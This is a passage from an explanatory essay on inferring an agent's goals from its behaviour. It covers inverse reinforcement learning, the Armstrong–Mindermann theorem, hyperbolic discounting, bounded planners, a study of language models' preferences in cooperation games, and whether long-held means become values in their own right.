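The same approach can help distinguish the possible reasons for the commuter's choice. Suppose cycling is cheaper, and the bus's only other advantage, if it has one, is that she enjoys it. An observer could arrange for early arrival to stop mattering, give her time to think, or show her that the bicycle ride takes 25 minutes:

| Why she takes the bus | Early arrival stops mattering | She then has time to think | She instead sees the correct cycling time |
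|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | Keeps taking it | Keeps taking it | Keeps taking it |
| She plans each trip, using the wrong cycling time | Switches at once | Has already switched | Switches at once |
| She looks up a stored rating for the bus | Keeps taking it | Switches if she recalculates | Switches if she recalculates |
| She has a habit that involves no stored value | Keeps taking it | Switches when she pays attention | Switches when she pays attention |

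The first test is the devaluation test used with rats. By itself, it can't distinguish a stored rating from enjoyment of the bus, so the observer also has to prompt the commuter to recalculate.

The results will usually change the odds without settling the question. Suppose the observer thinks enjoyment and a stored rating are equally likely. Suppose also that 80% of people with a stored rating would switch after seeing the map and having a week to think, compared with 10% of people who enjoy the bus. If the commuter switches, the probability that she was using a stored rating rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If she doesn't switch, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

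Prompting someone to think again can also change what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it was rational to choose in the Allais paradox, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. They might have corrected a mistake or given in to a persuasive experimenter. An experimenter could check by arguing just as hard for the opposite answer with another group. If as many people switched, the result would reflect how easily they could be persuaded, not which answer they would reach by thinking.

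### Inferring goals from flawed planners

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. Even perfect behaviour leaves some ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's choices determine the rewards only up to a quantity that depends on the state. For example, suppose an agent gains 5 points on entering a room, loses 5 on leaving it, and always has to leave eventually. If it doesn't discount the future, the two amounts cancel and don't affect its choices.

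A common approach to inferring preferences assumes that agents make random errors and that serious errors are rarer. But an agent with a stale value makes the same error every time, so under this assumption the error looks like a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead built a model that allows for several kinds of systematic error when inferring what an agent wants. They give the example of a smoker who wishes he could quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

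One error in their model is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18. If the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, the doughnut has a discounted value of 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal 18/6 = 3, so the agent heads for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 when the agent gets there and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 18/3 = 6, so the agent stops for a doughnut. An agent that foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

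Evans and colleagues showed their model an agent that chose the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, which is only slightly better than even and depends on the prior probability of random errors. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. In a related experiment, 120 people rated explanations for an agent's route after seeing evidence that it liked the café. They rated explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

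The model can also include false beliefs. An agent on the longer route might be avoiding doughnuts, or it might be heading for a noodle shop that it doesn't know has closed. In the second case, its mistake is much like relying on a stale value. We can't tell which explanation is right from the route alone, but we could from how the agent reacts to learning that the shop has closed.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even unlimited observation of agents such as hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the policy that would be best for them.

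Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, and show that some planner can produce any given policy from any given reward function. The commuter might want to arrive early and be planning with the wrong cycling time. She might want to take the bus and be planning perfectly. Or she might want to avoid the bus and always do the opposite of what would serve her goal. All three descriptions predict that she will take the bus. Watching her in more situations wouldn't show which is right, because an unrestricted planner can produce any behaviour in any situation.

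Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the whole policy. "She wants to do whatever she does" adds almost nothing to that, so it is among the simplest available. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's goals from their opposites. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human goals and errors is more complex than these degenerate ones.

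They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that observation alone can't supply these. The experiments with devalued food rely on such an assumption. When a rat presses a lever for pellets and then refuses to eat them, we take the refusal as the better evidence of what it wants. This is very plausible, but another planner and reward function would fit both actions equally well. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so inspecting the mechanism can narrow the possibilities. In the program for the number game, for example, we could see that the program takes the scores for final numbers as inputs and calculates the other entries from them.

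It is useful to assume that the agent plans sensibly but can only look a limited distance ahead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the shortest route to the orange star is no longer than before. A model with random errors can't explain the change, because the value of each star is the same. This suggests another way to test bounded agents, by making the calculation harder while keeping the payoffs fixed.

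Jacob and colleagues infer the agent's goals and its computing budget together. This is efficient if the agent's search could stop at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead passes through every shorter distance, so the observer can see from one run what the agent would do with each budget. In a simulated maze with five exits, the method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with random errors, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. But these agents followed the same model used to analyse them, which is the most favourable case for the method. When people played chess and a game about describing colours, the method did at least as well as the random-error model.

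A search budget is still different from a store of past results. A person who relies on stored results may seem to look far ahead in a familiar maze and hardly at all in a new one. A model that assumes a fresh search each time would have to give her a different budget for each maze. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) comes closer to describing her because the observer also infers the agent's current plan, which can carry over from one step to the next. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a related approach to help robots learn from a few demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator has limited ability to plan both the order of tasks and the movements they require.

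Stored values also change as an agent learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards. Suppose the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's most recent action is best. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of all the rewards. For example, a film viewer who settles on thrillers doesn't reveal whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

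A learner that keeps making random errors can reveal more about its preferences. If the viewer chooses each genre with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, then choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% means that thrillers are worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from averages of this kind if the learner's own estimates become accurate quickly enough and the observer knows how random the choices are. The results also require a fixed reference point for the rewards, since adding the same amount to every option would not change the choices.

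Neither case covers the commuter with the wrong travel time. She loses five minutes every morning, so her average loss never shrinks, and an observer who copied her last action would keep recommending the bus. To do better, the observer has to know what kind of mistake to look for. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's systematic errors gave more accurate estimates of their rewards than assuming perfect rationality.

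Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models playing games in which self-interest can conflict with the good of the group. They estimate how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimate how much it discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how precisely it picks the best action, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts without regard to value. A model that gives weight to the good of the group may look selfish if it plans only one step ahead, and a method that assumed perfect planning would misclassify this planning error as a preference.

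Abels and colleagues tested whether their estimates captured anything stable by fitting their model in one game and using it to predict choices in two others. The fitted models kept some predictive value in the new games. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what the language models did. When the researchers instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, the estimates broadly matched the instructions, with some differences between games and models. These results are much better evidence of stability than a good fit to past choices. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a different division between preferences and errors could produce equally good predictions.

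### When a means outlives its purpose

All these methods assume that the agent has a goal and that its errors are separate from that goal. The distinction is less clear when an agent has valued a means to a goal for a long time. Suppose a woman took up swimming years ago to cure a bad back. Her back no longer needs the exercise, but she still swims every morning and would be sorry to miss a day. It is unclear whether the value she places on swimming is out of date or whether she now cares about swimming for its own sake.

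*Coherence of Caches and Agents* treats a stored value as an error if it doesn't serve the agent's terminal utility. Wentworth's main example is an idea that includes the claim that spreading it is very important. Someone who accepts this claim may value spreading the idea even if doing so has no connection with anything else she wants, and she falls short of her own goals whenever she acts on that value.

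Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, holds that a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions rather than a single underlying goal. Past rewards strengthened each influence in particular circumstances, but the purpose of these values is not to obtain rewards. On this view, if swimming now guides the woman's decisions in the way her other values do, it is one of her values, and it isn't a mistake just because she started swimming to cure her back pain.

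The two views differ over the immediate reward in the Bellman equation. Suppose the woman's stored value for a morning swim is 5, and everything the swim leads to is now worth 0. The equation balances if the swim itself has an immediate reward of 5. If it has no reward, the stored value is 5 too high. We can't use the equation to decide which description is right, because it takes the rewards as given.

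Repeated experience can help tell the two apart. If the swim has no reward and the woman learns as a Q-learner would, each swim should lower its stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value would fall from 5 to about 0.6 after 20 swims. If she is still as keen after several hundred, something must be keeping the value up, or she isn't learning from these swims. This argument doesn't apply to things people avoid. Someone who avoids dogs because one bit him as a child has no new experiences to correct the value he stored.

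Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Wentworth's post, objected that people can fail to pursue distant goals coherently for reasons other than the spread of such ideas. Some things are simply pleasant or unpleasant now, and people form and update their values using a flawed and incomplete model of the world. The woman might swim because she enjoys the water, in which case there is no error to explain. Or she might mistakenly believe that her back would get worse if she stopped, in which case her value for swimming would follow correctly from a false belief.

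An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes also has difficulty predicting its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore studies the range of actions an agent might take in new situations when the observer is unsure of the agent's model of the world.

These explanations predict different reactions. If the woman swims for pleasure, she should swim less when the pool is unpleasantly cold. If she is worried about her back, good medical evidence should change her mind. If she is relying on an old calculation, she should lose interest once she redoes it. If she has come to value swimming itself, she may know all this and still want to go.

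We could also ask whether she would take a harmless pill that removed her desire to swim. The smoker who regrets smoking would probably be glad to take one that removed his craving, but the swimmer might refuse because she wants to keep caring about swimming. She might also refuse because she still thinks her back depends on swimming, so the observer should offer the pill only after she has seen the evidence about her back.
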